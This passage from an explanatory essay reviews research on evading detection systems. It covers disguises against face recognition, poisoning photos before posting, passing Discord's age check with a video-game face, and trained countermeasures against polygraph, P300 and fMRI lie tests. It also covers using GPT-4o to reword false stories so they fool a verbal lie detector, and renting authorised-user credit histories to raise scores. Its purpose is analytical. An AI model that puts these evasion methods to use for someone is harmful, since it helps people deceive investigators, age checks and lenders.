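The groups are too small for fine comparisons, as one black participant changes the recognition rate by 12.5 points. Petrelli and colleagues conclude that the halo hat's light washed out white faces and made black faces easier to recognise. The table is consistent with the first claim but not the second. In both years, one fewer black participant was recognised with the lit hat than with no disguise, so it is safer to conclude that the hat had little effect on whether they were recognised.

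### Covering a face and confusing the software

The change between the two years is the most useful part of the study. The clips were the same in 2024, but the software had improved and much of the protection had gone.

The researchers also used a regression to estimate the effect of each disguise on one leading configuration from each year. By these estimates, the two snoods became less effective between 2023 and 2024, but the goggles did not. The lined snood cut the odds of correct recognition to about a twentieth of the odds for a bare face in 2023, but only to about a quarter in 2024. The snood with crosses cut them to under a quarter in 2023 and to nearly two thirds in 2024. The goggles cut them to about a quarter in both years.

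A likely explanation is that the snoods are thin, so the shape of the face remains visible under the pattern and a better model can use it. Dusty goggles keep information about the eyes from reaching the camera, so even a better model has to rely on the rest of the face.

How much of the uncovered face the software needs depends on how many people it has to choose between. Petrelli and colleagues enlarged the database from 39 faces to about 3,000 and repeated the test with their single 2024 configuration. Recognition of bare faces hardly changed. Recognition of white participants in the lined snood fell from 62 to 20 percent, so the newer software's success against the snoods came partly from the small database. But for brown participants in the same snood, recognition fell only from 78 to 75 percent. With the goggles, recognition fell to 24 percent for white participants, 11 percent for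 brown participants and 12 percent for black participants.

The researchers chose these open-source systems so that no images of faces would leave their computers, and they accept that commercial systems are better. The disguises could also have been stronger. Early mock-ups of the glasses used ultraviolet lamps and worked very well, but the volunteers wore a visible-light version because it was safer and more comfortable.

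### When the software names somebody else

A disguise can make the software return no name or another person's name. One bearded Indian participant was the most frequent wrong answer for white participants. The software returned his name 55 times when they were bare-faced and about 950 times when they wore disguises. The second number covers ten conditions instead of one, so the rate per condition rose by roughly 70 percent. The researchers guess that he has a "common face". With the 2024 models, the most frequent wrong answer was another Indian participant, a woman.

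The software in this experiment could only choose among a few dozen volunteers, whereas police use a database of wanted people. Petrelli and colleagues cite a British evaluation in which the software found 89 percent of the people it should have found. It wrongly flagged one passer-by in 60,000 when the list had 1,000 names and one in 6,000 when it had 10,000. These false-alarm rates are for ordinary passers-by. If disguises raise them, protecting one person's privacy harms others who never agreed to it, and a human check of each match becomes more important.

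### Clothing sold as camouflage

By 2026 shoppers could buy various kinds of adversarial clothing. The Week's *Adversarial clothing could be the new trend* describes patterns meant to make software label the wearer as an animal or an object, and fabrics that reflect infrared light so that glare hides the face. Some makers are well established, such as Urban Privacy in Leipzig, which dates from 2017, according to Yaacov (2026) in *Can fashion beat facial recognition?* The Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review* lists prices from $8 for a mask to $770 for a garment by the Italian label Cap_able.

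The Mozilla reviewer walked past an Imou home security camera in each product to see whether it would send a "human detected" alert. The camera sent no alert for any of the clothes from two of the makers, Yelo Pomelo and AntiAI Clothing, but the same clothes did not work against a program that recognises body poses. A pair of glasses that blocks or reflects infrared light didn't prevent the camera's alert but did stop an iPhone from recognising its owner.

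This is a reasonable consumer test of one camera, but it did not test whether clothes prevent face recognition. Cap_able checks its designs against YOLO, a program that finds objects and people in images. If a face recognition system looks for faces only inside regions it has already labelled as people, fooling YOLO may hide the face too. If the system searches the whole image for faces, a patterned sweater makes little difference, because the face is still uncovered.

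The most ambitious project is noRecognition, by the cybersecurity specialist Bill Swearingen. Fast Company Middle East reports that its crowdfunded garments are meant to scramble 11 computer vision models, which would partly address the problem of patterns that work on only one. In June 2026 most of the work was still simulation, according to Startland News' *No Recognition* (2026). Swearingen had estimated that the computation would take seven years on a home computer, but a donated machine cut that to three months. In August, Swearingen and the video makers Donut Media ran the first public test at the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas. They wrapped a Toyota Yaris in one of the patterns and drove it past a camera made by Flock, whose products identify vehicles and people. TechSpot writes that Swearingen told reporters it worked, but the video had not yet been released. A single drive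 past one camera is weak evidence that the pattern hides cars, and it does not show whether the patterns hide faces.

The security writer Bruce Schneier thinks most of this is theatre. "Without serious testing, there is no reason to trust the technology," Schneier (2026) writes in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, adding that a new version of the software might undo even a tested design. His complaint about testing is slightly too strong if it covers Mozilla's small trial, but it is right about face recognition. Petrelli's re-test is good evidence for his point about new versions. Some sellers agree. Rachele Didero, Cap_able's founder, told The New York Sun (*The Ugly Sweaters That Make You Invisible to Face Recognition Technology*) that the garments could not possibly protect people forever. Vargas (2026), in *Anti-surveillance clothing is getting cheaper,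 but don’t expect an invisibility cloak*, considers the clothes more useful as a statement about privacy than as protection. Schneier's worry applies to buyers who rely on the clothes for protection, since those who buy them to make a statement lose nothing when the software improves.

### Standing out to people

Patterns that make a face hard for software to read tend to attract people's attention. The computer scientist Erik Learned-Miller told Communications of the ACM that makeup which leaves you looking "like a mime artist" won't help you to be inconspicuous. A guard can follow the one person with a striped face, and a witness will remember her. Other software can also track her by the stripes. If one person in 10,000 in a city wears them, a search of other cameras for stripes will find very few people, and one clear view of her before she put the paint on may be enough to identify her.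 Her phone and bank card also still reveal her location. As with the loan applicant who has an empty inbox, her attempt to hide is informative because so few people make one.

Cone Magazine's *Opacity Is a Right* describes a man in London who covered his face to avoid a police scan. Officers surrounded him and fined him for disturbing public order. Some places also ban masks outright, which is one reason Harvey's designs rearrange facial features without covering the face.

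If everyone wore the same disguise, no wearer would stand out. But then developers would have plenty of examples to train on, and Learned-Miller expects that they would soon get around widespread makeup as they did around masks during the pandemic. Guetta's natural-looking makeup avoids the dilemma, at the price of a design that is hard to produce. Borsukiewicz and colleagues are frank that covering the face is usually simpler and stronger than their paint. They see the paint as a way to raise the cost of mass surveillance, with possible uses at protests and parades. (The Luxembourg army paid for the research.)

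### Altering photographs before posting them

Face recognition also needs a named photograph to compare with. The American company Clearview AI had collected 3 billion images from public websites by 2020, and a person whose pictures are among them can be found however careful she is. Fawkes, a program released that year, lets people alter their pictures before posting them. It changes pixels too slightly for anyone to notice, but the changes shift the numbers a network extracts towards those of a different face. A company that copies the altered pictures stores a false description of the person, so when a street camera later films her real face, nothing under her name resembles it. Biometric Update reported a 100 percent success rate in tests against systems from Amazon and Microsoft. A similar tool called LowKey followed in 2021.

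Both tools alter a person's photos and leave her face as it was, so she doesn't stand out to anybody. But *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, a 2021 paper by Evani Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, argues that companies have the advantage because they can respond after a photo is posted. She has to choose the alteration before posting, and she can't improve a copy that a company has already made. The company can keep that copy and apply whatever model exists in five years. Even if the company doesn't know about the alteration, the later model may be immune to it by accident. A company that does know can download the tool, alter its own photos and train a network to give the altered and original versions the same description. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues demonstrated both methods.

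They therefore reject the arms race comparison here, because in a race each side can respond. A person can change her makeup when the cameras change, but if the company later learns to defeat the alterations, every altered picture it has kept is exposed. Video from a street camera raises the same problem, as the 2024 re-test of the snoods illustrates. Altering a photo before posting it may still be worthwhile if the danger is a search next month, but it is a bad way to protect something that will still matter in ten years. A friend can defeat it sooner by posting one unaltered, named picture.

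### Looking older to a machine

Some websites and apps now estimate users' ages from their faces to keep children out. Like face recognition, the software detects a face and extracts features, but it then predicts an age instead of searching for a match. A mask or a snood doesn't help a minor get through, because the software has to detect the minor's face and overestimate their age. Harvey points out that a design against age estimation would have to target that algorithm separately.

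Unlike a passer-by, the minor holds the camera, chooses the lighting and learns the result at once, so she can use trial and error, as Poellinitz did with her phone, if the service allows several attempts. She can also show the camera someone else's face. Developers try to prevent this with liveness checks, which look for blinking, skin texture or depth, but these can fail. In July 2025, when new British rules made such checks common, PC Gamer reported that its staff had passed the one on Discord, a chat service, by pointing the camera at a character in the video game *Death Stranding*, whose expression a player can control. Because the staff were adults, their test doesn't show how many minors have used the trick.

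## Resisting lie detectors

Lie detectors measure sweating, breathing or brain activity, which a person can't cover or swap for somebody else's, as she can with her face on camera. But she has some control over them, and most lie detectors compare one of her reactions with another. She therefore doesn't have to suppress the reaction that gives her away if she can produce an equally large one elsewhere in the test.

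### Two tests that compare reactions

The comparison question test is the most common polygraph test. The polygraph records breathing, blood pressure and the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with sweat, while the person answers two kinds of question. Relevant questions are about the matter under investigation, such as "Did you take the money from the safe?" Comparison questions are about something that almost everyone lies about or feels unsure of, such as "Have you ever taken anything that wasn't yours?" Honts, Thurber and Handler (2021) explain in *A comprehensive meta-analysis of the comparison question polygraph test* that a guilty person should react more to the relevant questions and an innocent person more to the comparison questions. The examiner scores the difference and reports that the person was deceptive, the person was truthful or the test was inconclusive.

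The concealed information test checks for recognition instead of lies. Suppose the police know that a burglar took a ring and have told nobody. They show a suspect the words "watch", "bracelet", "ring", "necklace" and "brooch" and see whether she reacts most to "ring". An innocent person has a one in five chance of reacting most to that word. If the police have four such details, with five options each, an innocent person would react most to the right option all four times in only one test out of 625. But the method needs details that the culprit noticed and remembers and that no innocent suspect has heard. Japan is the only country whose police use it widely, and Honts and colleagues estimate that even they use it in about 0.6 percent of criminal cases.

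Suppose a guilty woman's reaction scores 8 on a relevant question and 5 on a comparison question. The gap of 3 counts against her. If she can raise her reaction to the comparison question to 10, the gap reverses and she looks innocent, even though she reacts to the relevant question as strongly as before. If she calms herself and both scores fall by 2, the gap is still 3. Relative scores also matter in the concealed information test, where she would need to react to the watch and the bracelet as much as to the ring.

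### Trained and untrained liars

In *Mental and physical countermeasures reduce the accuracy of polygraph tests*, Honts, Raskin and Kircher (1994) trained people to beat a lie detector. They recruited 120 people from the general community, of whom 20 were innocent and 100 were guilty of a mock crime. They taught 80 of the guilty to perform either a small physical act or a mental exercise during the comparison questions. An examiner then tested everyone with the techniques used in real cases. About half of the trained people beat the test, and the mental exercise worked as well as the physical act. Both were hard to detect by observation or with instruments.

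People who have to invent their own countermeasures seem to do much worse. *Effects of Spontaneous Countermeasures on the Physiological Detection of Deception* (Honts, Raskin and colleagues, 1988) covers 65 people in four mock-crime experiments that offered cash for passing. Sixty percent of the guilty said they had tried a countermeasure, usually relaxing or controlling their breathing. Independent evaluators still judged 80 percent of the participants correctly and 3 percent wrongly, and found the other 17 percent inconclusive. Further analysis found that the attempts, which the examiners didn't notice, had no effect on the results.

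A likely explanation is that relaxing lowers both reactions and leaves the gap between them unchanged, while the trained people raised only the reaction that helped them. But with 65 participants, the 1988 analysis could have missed a small effect. The National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, complains in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) that most countermeasure studies never checked whether the technique had changed the bodily reactions it was meant to change. It also notes that the training in such experiments was very short. Half of the trained people still failed, perhaps because some people are worse at this or because they needed more practice. American prosecutors have taken such training seriously enough to charge people who sold it.

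The concealed information test, which some researchers had hoped would be safer, is also vulnerable to countermeasures. *Mental and Physical Countermeasures Reduce the Accuracy of the Concealed Knowledge Test*, a 1996 paper on a mock-crime experiment with 40 people, reports that the physical countermeasure reduced accuracy and that the mental one did so to a lesser extent. Some measurements may be harder to disturb than others. *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test*, a 2012 overview, describes two studies in which mental countermeasures made skin conductance much less useful but had no effect on detection from breathing. An examiner who suspects mental countermeasures could therefore give more weight to breathing, at least until people learn to manipulate that too.

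Innocent people also use countermeasures, because they don't trust the test. In a laboratory study by Honts and two colleagues in 2001, about 46 percent of innocent participants and 68 percent of guilty ones said they had tried some. The National Research Council cites evidence that some countermeasures make innocent people look more deceptive, and several agencies told it that they may treat people they catch using countermeasures as if they had failed. Examiners say that they can spot countermeasures, but most of the studies the council reviewed suggest that they do it badly. Motion sensors can detect some kinds of muscle tensing, but the council found no evidence that examiners can detect purely mental methods.

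### What a mock crime can show

The 1994 experiment is good evidence that a little training can change the verdict of a standard polygraph test. The researchers used a mock crime and decided who would be guilty, so they knew who was lying, which examiners in real investigations often never learn. They could also give trained and untrained liars the same test. The experiment doesn't show what proportion of spies would pass.

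The main difficulty is that the stakes in experiments are too low. A participant who fails a mock-crime test loses a cash bonus at most, whereas a real suspect may lose her job or her liberty. The National Research Council says that the consequences in laboratory studies almost never match those of real examinations. It is unclear which way this biases the results. Fear might make a real suspect react so strongly to the relevant questions that no countermeasure could match the reaction, or it might make her practise countermeasures for months. In most of the experiments, the examiners were also researchers or their assistants, who had no reason to press for a confession as a skilled interrogator would.

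The council found no published research on people who were both highly motivated and extensively trained, the case that matters most to a security agency. It also wanted other laboratories to repeat the work, because most of the evidence that countermeasures succeed came from Honts and co-authors.

Honts, Thurber and Handler argue from a meta-analysis of 138 datasets that laboratory results do generalise. They report a correlation of 0.69 between actual guilt or innocence and test outcomes, and find that accuracy rises with participants' motivation. Honts firmly defends the test, and Handler works for Converus, a lie-detection company. Critics such as William Iacono and Gershon Ben-Shakhar maintain that the test's real error rate is unknown. Even if the meta-analysis is right about the accuracy of ordinary tests, it doesn't show how well countermeasures work when the stakes are high. That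 would take experiments that vary the stakes for people using countermeasures.

### A race in brain-based tests

David Lykken, the psychologist who devised the concealed information test, wrote in 1998 that countermeasures were unlikely to work against a version that measured brain activity. The brain responds within a few hundred milliseconds, and as far as he knew, nobody had shown that people could alter that response at will.

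The P300 is a change in voltage that electrodes on the scalp pick up roughly 300 to 800 milliseconds after someone sees a rare and meaningful item. In the early P300 test, a screen shows one word about every three seconds. A sixth of the words are the secret detail, a sixth are a target word, and the rest are irrelevant. The person presses "yes" for the target and "no" for everything else, including the secret detail if she is hiding it. The target is there to make her pay attention, since she will miss it if she ignores the screen. Software then repeatedly draws random samples of her brain responses and averages each sample. If the averages show with 90 percent confidence that the secret detail produces a larger P300 than the irrelevant words, the software classifies her as guilty.

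Rosenfeld, Soskins and colleagues (2004), in *Simple, effective countermeasures to P300-based tests of detection of concealed information*, defeated this test by having participants make an imperceptible movement or imagine a particular event each time an irrelevant word appeared. Because participants now had to respond to these words, the words produced P300s too. In a mock theft with six secret details, the test identified nine of 11 guilty students who used no countermeasure, but only two of 11 who did. It also wrongly identified one of 11 innocent students as guilty.

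A second experiment used a single secret, the participant's date of birth. The test caught 12 of 13 people in the first week and 6 of 12 in the second, when they used the countermeasure. In the third week the researchers told them to stop using it, and the test still caught only 7 of 12. Their reaction times had returned to normal, which suggests they had obeyed. Another group took the test in all three weeks without learning the countermeasure, and the test still caught 9 of 10 of them in the third week. Practice with the countermeasure may therefore have had a lasting effect on how people's brains responded to the words, though the groups were small and the researchers couldn't explain how.

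Reaction times partly revealed the countermeasure. In the birthday experiment, most people took more than twice as long to answer the irrelevant words when they used it, because they had to remember which action went with which word. In the mock theft, though, at least five countermeasure users were as quick as guilty participants who didn't use it, and all five beat the test. In a follow-up, people found it easy to slow all their answers equally.

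The operators' reply came four years later from the same laboratory. Rosenfeld, Labkovsky and colleagues (2008), in *The Complex Trial Protocol (CTP)*, reasoned that the old test asked people to do two things at once. They had to decide whether a word was the target, and this took attention away from recognising the secret detail, which made its P300 smaller and easier to match. The new protocol separates the two tasks:

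1. A word appears in white, and the person presses one button to show that she has seen it. She has nothing to decide.
2. After a pause of a little over a second, the word appears again in colour, and she presses one button for green and another for any other colour.

Only the brain's response to the white word counts towards the verdict. The researchers expected the secret detail to produce a larger P300 than before, one that would still exceed the response to the irrelevant words even when people had secretly made those words meaningful.

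Researchers tested the countermeasure on 12 students who knew the science of the P300 and had several days to learn the technique. The test caught 11 of them in the first week, 10 in the second, when they used the countermeasure, and 11 in the third. A stricter rule required the response to the secret detail to exceed the largest response to an irrelevant word, instead of the average one. Under that rule, the test caught only 8 students in the second week. This rose to 10 when the researchers excluded irrelevant words that drew suspiciously slow answers.

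All 12 were also slower in the second week than in the first. An examiner will rarely have a suspect's times from an earlier session without countermeasures, but the new test has another clue that doesn't require an earlier session. People normally took slightly longer to respond to the secret detail than to the irrelevant words, and the countermeasure reversed this. The researchers repeated the experiment with 12 members of the Chicago public, recruited through an agency, who learned the countermeasure only just before the test. The results were similar.

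The redesign has mostly held up, though it needed further changes. *Mock crime application of the Complex Trial Protocol (CTP)* reports that the test correctly classified 92 percent of participants, including countermeasure users. According to the developers' own *Review of recent studies and issues regarding the P300-based complex trial protocol* (2013), accuracy in mock crimes later fell from 90 to 75 percent, and changes such as giving people feedback on their performance during the test restored it. In *An independent validation of the EEG-based complex trial protocol*, another group correctly identified all 14 innocent students, 15 of 16 guilty students who used no countermeasures, and 14 of 15 who did.

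### What the combined studies say

Knappe, Ullsperger and Kirschner (2025), in *Decoding deception with the P300*, combined 54 studies and experimental conditions. The average effect size was 1.59, which means the typical guilty person scored 1.59 standard deviations above the typical innocent one. By the paper's conversion formula, a randomly chosen guilty person would score higher than a randomly chosen innocent one about 87 percent of the time. Results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find an effect size anywhere from 0.31 to 2.87.

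The effect was 1.76 for the complex trial protocol and 1.35 for the older test. Across both tests, it was 1.35 with countermeasures and 1.67 without them, a difference that could be due to chance. But most of the studies of countermeasures used the complex protocol, which was built to resist them, so Knappe and colleagues ran a regression that lets the influence of countermeasures differ between the two tests. Countermeasures reduced the effect by 1.05 in the older test, and the complex protocol offset this by 1.11.

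For mock crimes, these estimates imply that countermeasures reduce the effect in the older test from 1.30 to 0.25. On the scale used for the 87 percent figure, that is a drop from 82 to 57 percent, where guessing would score 50. In the complex protocol, the effect stays at about 1.3.

This is the best overall evidence that the redesign worked, but it is thinner than a total of 54 studies makes it look. Only four of the mock-crime conditions tested countermeasures against the older test, and three of those came from one experiment. Only two tested them against the complex protocol, with effect sizes of 2.80 and 0.53. The paper's list also mislabels one group from the 2004 experiment as having taken the complex protocol, which didn't exist yet. Every study took place in a laboratory, mostly with healthy young adults. In 2004 Rosenfeld and colleagues knew of only one published field study of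 a P300 test, in which the test did about as well as guessing.

The new test withstood the countermeasure, but the same laboratory produced both, and the people who tried to beat the test were laboratory volunteers with little to lose. Someone with more at stake might look for a different method, or practise with equipment that shows her own responses. *Resistance of a short-term memory concealed information test* suggests that such practice would help. It examined another concealed information test, which tracks eye movements across familiar and unfamiliar faces, and found that individual feedback was an effective way to train people to thwart it, although software that classified their eye movements could still detect most of what they were hiding.

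### Brain scanners

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood flow to show which parts of the brain are active. Companies were selling lie detection based on it before anyone had tested countermeasures. *Lying in the Scanner* (Ganis, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2011) tested covert movements like those in the P300 experiments against an fMRI concealed information test. The scanner detected deception in 100 percent of participants without countermeasures and in 33 percent with them.

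A brain scanner can detect covert movements, because planning a movement activates the motor cortex. *The effect of mental countermeasures on neuroimaging-based concealed information tests* (Hsu, Begliomini and colleagues, 2019) therefore tested a purely mental method. Twenty participants hid a secret digit, first without a countermeasure and then while directing their attention to make the secret digit less meaningful and the other digits more so. The countermeasure did not significantly slow their answers, so reaction times would have been little help to an examiner.

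The method seems to have worked mainly by weakening the response to the secret. In the seven brain regions that the researchers had chosen from the earlier study, the response to the secret digit fell from 3.22 to 2.06 units. The response to the other digits rose only from 0.71 to 0.89, which could be chance. People beat the polygraph in the opposite way, by strengthening their responses to the other questions. The National Research Council found a widespread belief that nobody can dampen the telltale reaction on a polygraph, but it found no studies that had tested this.

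Hsu and colleagues measured accuracy as the chance that a random person with a secret scores above a random person without one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The countermeasure reduced accuracy from 0.86 to 0.71 when the software used average activity in the seven regions, but only from 0.80 to 0.79 when it used the whole brain. However, the researchers got the 0.79 after training the software on examples of people using the countermeasure. An operator would more likely have trained it on liars who weren't using the countermeasure, and the table shows the results of that training. The hit rate in the table is the share of people with a secret whom the software catches if it also wrongly flags 20 percent of those without one.

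| What the software used | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Hit rate before | Hit rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity in seven regions | 0.84 | 0.71 | 80% | 61% |
| Detailed activity in those regions | 0.84 | 0.68 | 75% | 37% |
| Detailed activity in the whole brain | 0.79 | 0.73 | 65% | 42% |

The fall from 0.79 to 0.73 in the whole-brain analysis is not statistically significant, and Hsu and colleagues suggest that this analysis may be more robust. With 20 participants and a hit rate that drops by about a third, the study does not establish this.

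### Rewriting a false story

Software can also look for lies in people's writing, without attaching any equipment to them. It trains on stories already known to be true or false and learns which words and patterns go with each. A liar can try to evade it by asking a language model to reword a false story.

Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025), in *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, tested attacks on verbal lie detectors using 243 true stories about recent events in people's lives and 262 that other people had invented from short summaries. Of the two detectors they built, one counted words and short phrases and classified 64 percent of the original stories correctly. The other, a language model given extra training on such stories, classified 78 percent correctly.

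The researchers first had GPT-4-turbo rewrite the false stories to seem truthful to people. The word-counting detector was unaffected, at 64 to 65 percent. The stronger detector fell to 71 percent with one set of instructions and 77 percent with another. They then used a newer model, GPT-4o, and aimed at the word-counting detector itself. GPT-4o received the ten word stems that mattered most to the detector, several of them about time, such as "ago" and "recent", along with the detector's estimate of how likely each story was to be true. Accuracy fell to 51 percent. When GPT-4o aimed at human readers instead, the same detector stayed at 63 percent. (The paper's abstract gives 63 to 78 percent for attacks that missed their target, but the 78 is the stronger detector's score on the original stories.)

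At 51 percent accuracy, the detector did little better than guessing. It labelled 55 percent of the false stories as false, down from 80 percent before the rewriting, but it also labelled 54 percent of the true ones as false. The rewriting had barely changed what the stories said, by a standard measure of similarity in meaning. The detector had learned wording that happened to be common in true stories, and a language model can copy that wording without making a story any truer.

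People were vulnerable in the same way. Readers asked directly whether a story was deceptive did no better than chance, even on the originals. Readers who rated how detailed each story was did slightly better, giving true stories scores 0.30 standard deviations higher than false ones. That gap disappeared when GPT-4o's rewrites targeted human readers, but was 0.36 when they targeted the detector. The study didn't test rewrites meant to fool both, which a liar would need if a statement were going to both a detective and a piece of software.

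The result depends on what the liar knows. GPT-4o had inside information about a simple detector, and a suspect or an insurance claimant would seldom have that information. The researchers didn't aim rewrites directly at the stronger detector, so its scores of 71 and 77 percent don't show that it would withstand them. They also didn't retrain either detector on rewritten stories, which an operator would probably try next. Retraining might work for a while, because the false stories were already shorter than the true ones, and rewriting aimed at the detector widened the gap in length from 0.37 to 0.96 standard deviations. A retrained detector could use that difference until liars started asking for longer stories.

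## Raising credit and eligibility scores without changing what they measure

A borrower has much less control over her credit record than a liar has over the words a detector reads, because the record comes from banks. Each month they report what she owes and whether she has paid, so she can normally change the record only by borrowing and repaying. In the United States, though, she can also have someone else's borrowing and repayment history added to it.

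### What a credit score predicts

An American credit score ranks people by how likely they are to fall badly behind on a debt. *Credit Where None is Due?* (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2010) uses a model that Federal Reserve staff built to resemble commercial ones. It predicts whether a person will be at least 90 days late on any account during the next 18 months. Its inputs come from a list of 312 measures of a person's credit record, such as the age of the oldest account and the number of serious late payments. Scores run from 0 to 100 and show a person's rank, so someone with a score of 25 ranks above about a quarter of the population. One point is worth roughly five on the scale of FICO, the best-known commercial score.

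Some of these inputs, such as an old account or a long run of on-time payments, take years to build. Others can change within weeks, especially utilisation, the share of a person's credit limit that is in use. Utilisation makes up about 30 percent of a FICO score, according to *Will Being an Authorized User Help My Credit?* by Experian, one of the credit bureaus that keep these records.

### Renting a stranger's history

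An authorised user has the cardholder's permission to use a credit card but isn't liable for the bill. When the bank reports the account to the credit bureaus, its whole history also appears on the user's record, including the years before she joined, so a 19-year-old's record can show a spotless account opened before she was born.

In the 1970s women complained that they couldn't get credit because banks had reported joint accounts in their husbands' names alone. In response, the Federal Reserve's Regulation B has since 1975 required lenders to report an account for a spouse who is an authorised user, and to consider its history when that spouse applies for credit. Banks generally report all authorised users without marking which are spouses, so credit score developers can't tell spouses from other users. FICO traditionally gave these accounts the same weight as a person's own.

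In 2007 companies began selling customers places as authorised users on strangers' credit cards. Customers paid between $1,000 and $2,000, and a cardholder could earn about $200 a month. Customers received neither a card nor the account number, so they bought only the account's credit history. Avery and colleagues point out that the cardholder still took a risk, because an authorised user who got a card directly from the bank could legally spend on it.

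FICO at first announced that its next model would ignore authorised-user accounts. That would also have excluded the accounts of wives whom the regulation protects, so as a compromise FICO 8 counts authorised-user accounts but gives them less weight. Duque-Ribeiro, writing for the company in *FICO assists FTC in case against credit repair organization*, says the new design protects lenders from this kind of gaming but doesn't explain how. VantageScore, a rival, leaves the accounts out. The legal duty to consider a spouse's account falls on the lender, not the company that builds the score.

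Blumenfeld (2019), in *Authorized User Marketplaces*, reports that his fraud-detection company, SentiLink, kept finding applicants with artificially high credit scores, and that paying to be added to someone else's credit card as an authorized user was one of the most common ways to get one. He has a commercial interest in this claim, but the websites he names were selling these places openly more than a decade after the practice came to light.

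### Who gains from an added account

Avery and colleagues took 232,467 credit records from 2003 and calculated how each person's score would change if they became an authorised user on an excellent card. The imaginary account dated from March 1987 and had a $15,000 limit, a $1 balance and no late payments. They chose it to show roughly the most that a buyer could gain. The last column of the table gives the share of subprime borrowers, the riskiest grade, who would have moved up to near-prime or better.

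| Borrowers | Average score before | Average gain | Subprime borrowers who move up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 50.0 | 6.9 | 28% |
| Oldest account under two years old | 37.9 | 22.4 | 43% |
| Two accounts or fewer | 44.6 | 19.4 | 50% |
| More than ten accounts | 53.7 | 3.5 | 19% |
| Two or more late payments in two years | 11.3 | 5.8 | 8% |

A gain of 22.4 is equivalent to about 110 FICO points. People with short records gain this much because one more account makes up a large share of the data the model has on them. For someone with a history of missed payments, the added account doesn't remove those missed payments from the record. About 1 percent of people would have lost points, mainly because the extra account moved them into a category that the model scores with a different formula.

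These results are consistent with evidence that FICO gave in court. The Federal Trade Commission had sued RCA Credit Services for claiming that an added account would always lift a customer's score into the 700s. FICO's simulations showed that this rarely happened to people with low scores, and RCA lost. In the Federal Reserve simulation, Avery and colleagues show that subprime borrowers gained only about 5 to 10 points on average, or 25 to 50 on FICO's scale. A gain of that size can move someone up a grade and still leave them far below 700. Fewer than 1 percent of subprime borrowers skipped a grade and became prime.

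If the accounts are so easy to abuse, the obvious remedy is to drop them. Avery and colleagues rebuilt their model without them and compared how well the two versions separated people who later paid from people who didn't. A common yardstick is the largest gap, at any score, between the share of bad payers and the share of good payers who fall below it. The gap was 57.1 percentage points with the accounts and 57.0 without them. Among people with no more than two accounts, it fell from 42.7 to 40.2. (The benefit is patchy, since among people with three to five accounts the gap grew from 51.6 to 53.6 when the accounts were left out.)

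A husband's card can help predict whether his wife will repay her own loan, because the couple may share an income or she may pay the household's bills. A stranger's card has no such connection with the person who rents a place on it, and shows at most that she had $1,000 to spare and wanted a better score. The study's records date from before companies began selling these places, so they show how well the accounts predict repayment when most of them come from families. As more people rent, the accounts will become less predictive, and a model fitted to the old records will give them too much weight.

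### Credit histories from parents

Parents can give their children the same advantage for free by adding them to a credit card as authorised users. Some card issuers accept authorised users of any age, and Fortune (2023) found many TikTok videos that present the practice as a secret of the wealthy. Money (2026) reports on research at Rice University and the University of Wisconsin-Madison that calls the result "nepo credit". About 16 percent of 21-year-olds are authorised users, nearly double the share in 2010.

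The researchers analysed 16 years of credit data and found that young authorised users had scores 22 to 42 points higher than other people their age, depending on how long they had been on the card. This fits the earlier study by Avery and colleagues fairly well. In that study, the authorised-user accounts found on real records added about 5 points, or 25 on FICO's scale, for people with less than two years of credit history of their own.

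Among young people who started with the same score, those who had borrowed a parent's credit history were 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points more likely to fall at least 90 days behind than those who had earned their own. For those with long borrowed histories, the difference was 1.7 to 1.9 points. The researchers conclude that borrowed histories inflate scores relative to true credit quality. The direction of the effect is clear, but its size is hard to judge without knowing how often those with earned histories defaulted.

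This is compatible with the finding that such accounts improve predictions, because an informative signal can still deserve less weight than it gets. Frankel and Kartik's model gives reason to expect this of signals that people can manipulate. On this evidence, FICO's decision to discount the accounts was sounder than counting them in full or dropping them, though no public figures show whether the discount is the right size.

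The borrowed points made authorised users 2.7 percentage points more likely to get a car loan and 2.9 percentage points more likely to get a mortgage. The researchers estimate that a credit score 30 points higher saves about $13,000 in interest on a 30-year mortgage of $350,000. Authorised users' scores then drift down over a few years towards what their own repayments justify. In *Born to be Subprime*, Bach, Campa and colleagues find instead that initial scores are very persistent, and that an inherited history has lasting effects on access to credit because it raises the first score. Both findings could be true if a good first loan helps some people build a good record of their own while others fall behind.

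Only parents with good credit can pass it on to their children. Avery and colleagues found authorised-user accounts on the records of 40 percent of white borrowers and 20 percent of black borrowers, although black borrowers would have gained slightly more from a hypothetical card. This unequal ability to game a signal makes it less informative.

### Paying down a card

Guides to credit scores routinely advise people to pay down their balances, which can be either gaming or improvement. Suppose a woman owes $3,000 on a card with a $6,000 limit, so her utilisation is 50 percent. If she pays off $1,500 from her wages, her utilisation falls to 25 percent and her finances improve because she has less debt to manage. If she pays $1,500 just before the bank reports her balance and spends it again the next day, her score rises just as much, but her finances are the same as before. This is gaming,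 but the credit bureau receives the same number as if she had reduced her debt.

She also reaches 25 percent if the bank doubles her limit. That is harder to classify, because she owes the same amount but has more credit to fall back on in a bad month. *Building Credit Histories* (2025) finds that when people open another card, their existing lenders typically raise their limits, especially for new borrowers. It interprets this as a sign that each lender treats credit from another as good news about the borrower. If so, a lender deceived by a borrowed history may mislead other lenders that never saw the inflated score.

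Joining someone else's card can reduce utilisation too, since the added limit counts as the user's. LendingTree, a loan marketplace, looked at about 5,000 people with middling credit scores who became authorised users in the winter of 2024–25. Among those whose utilisation fell, the average went from 57 to 38 percent, but their scores rose by only 3 points. Those whose utilisation rose, presumably because the cardholder owed a lot, lost 34 points. There was no comparison group, but the small gain makes sense for people who already had other cards. The large loss suggests that it is risky to join a relative's card without asking about the balance.

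A score can also affect the outcome it is supposed to predict. *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores* studies this using a rule about lenders' checks on applicants. Each check lowers the applicant's score, but several within 14 days count as one. Someone whose checks were 14 days apart can therefore have nearly the same record as someone whose checks were 15 days apart, but a different score. An extra counted check lowered scores by five points on average. This made no difference to default among people with clean records, but among people with earlier negative marks, default over the next two years rose by 3.2 percentage points. Their lower scores presumably made credit more expensive or unavailable, which made it harder for them to keep up with payments.

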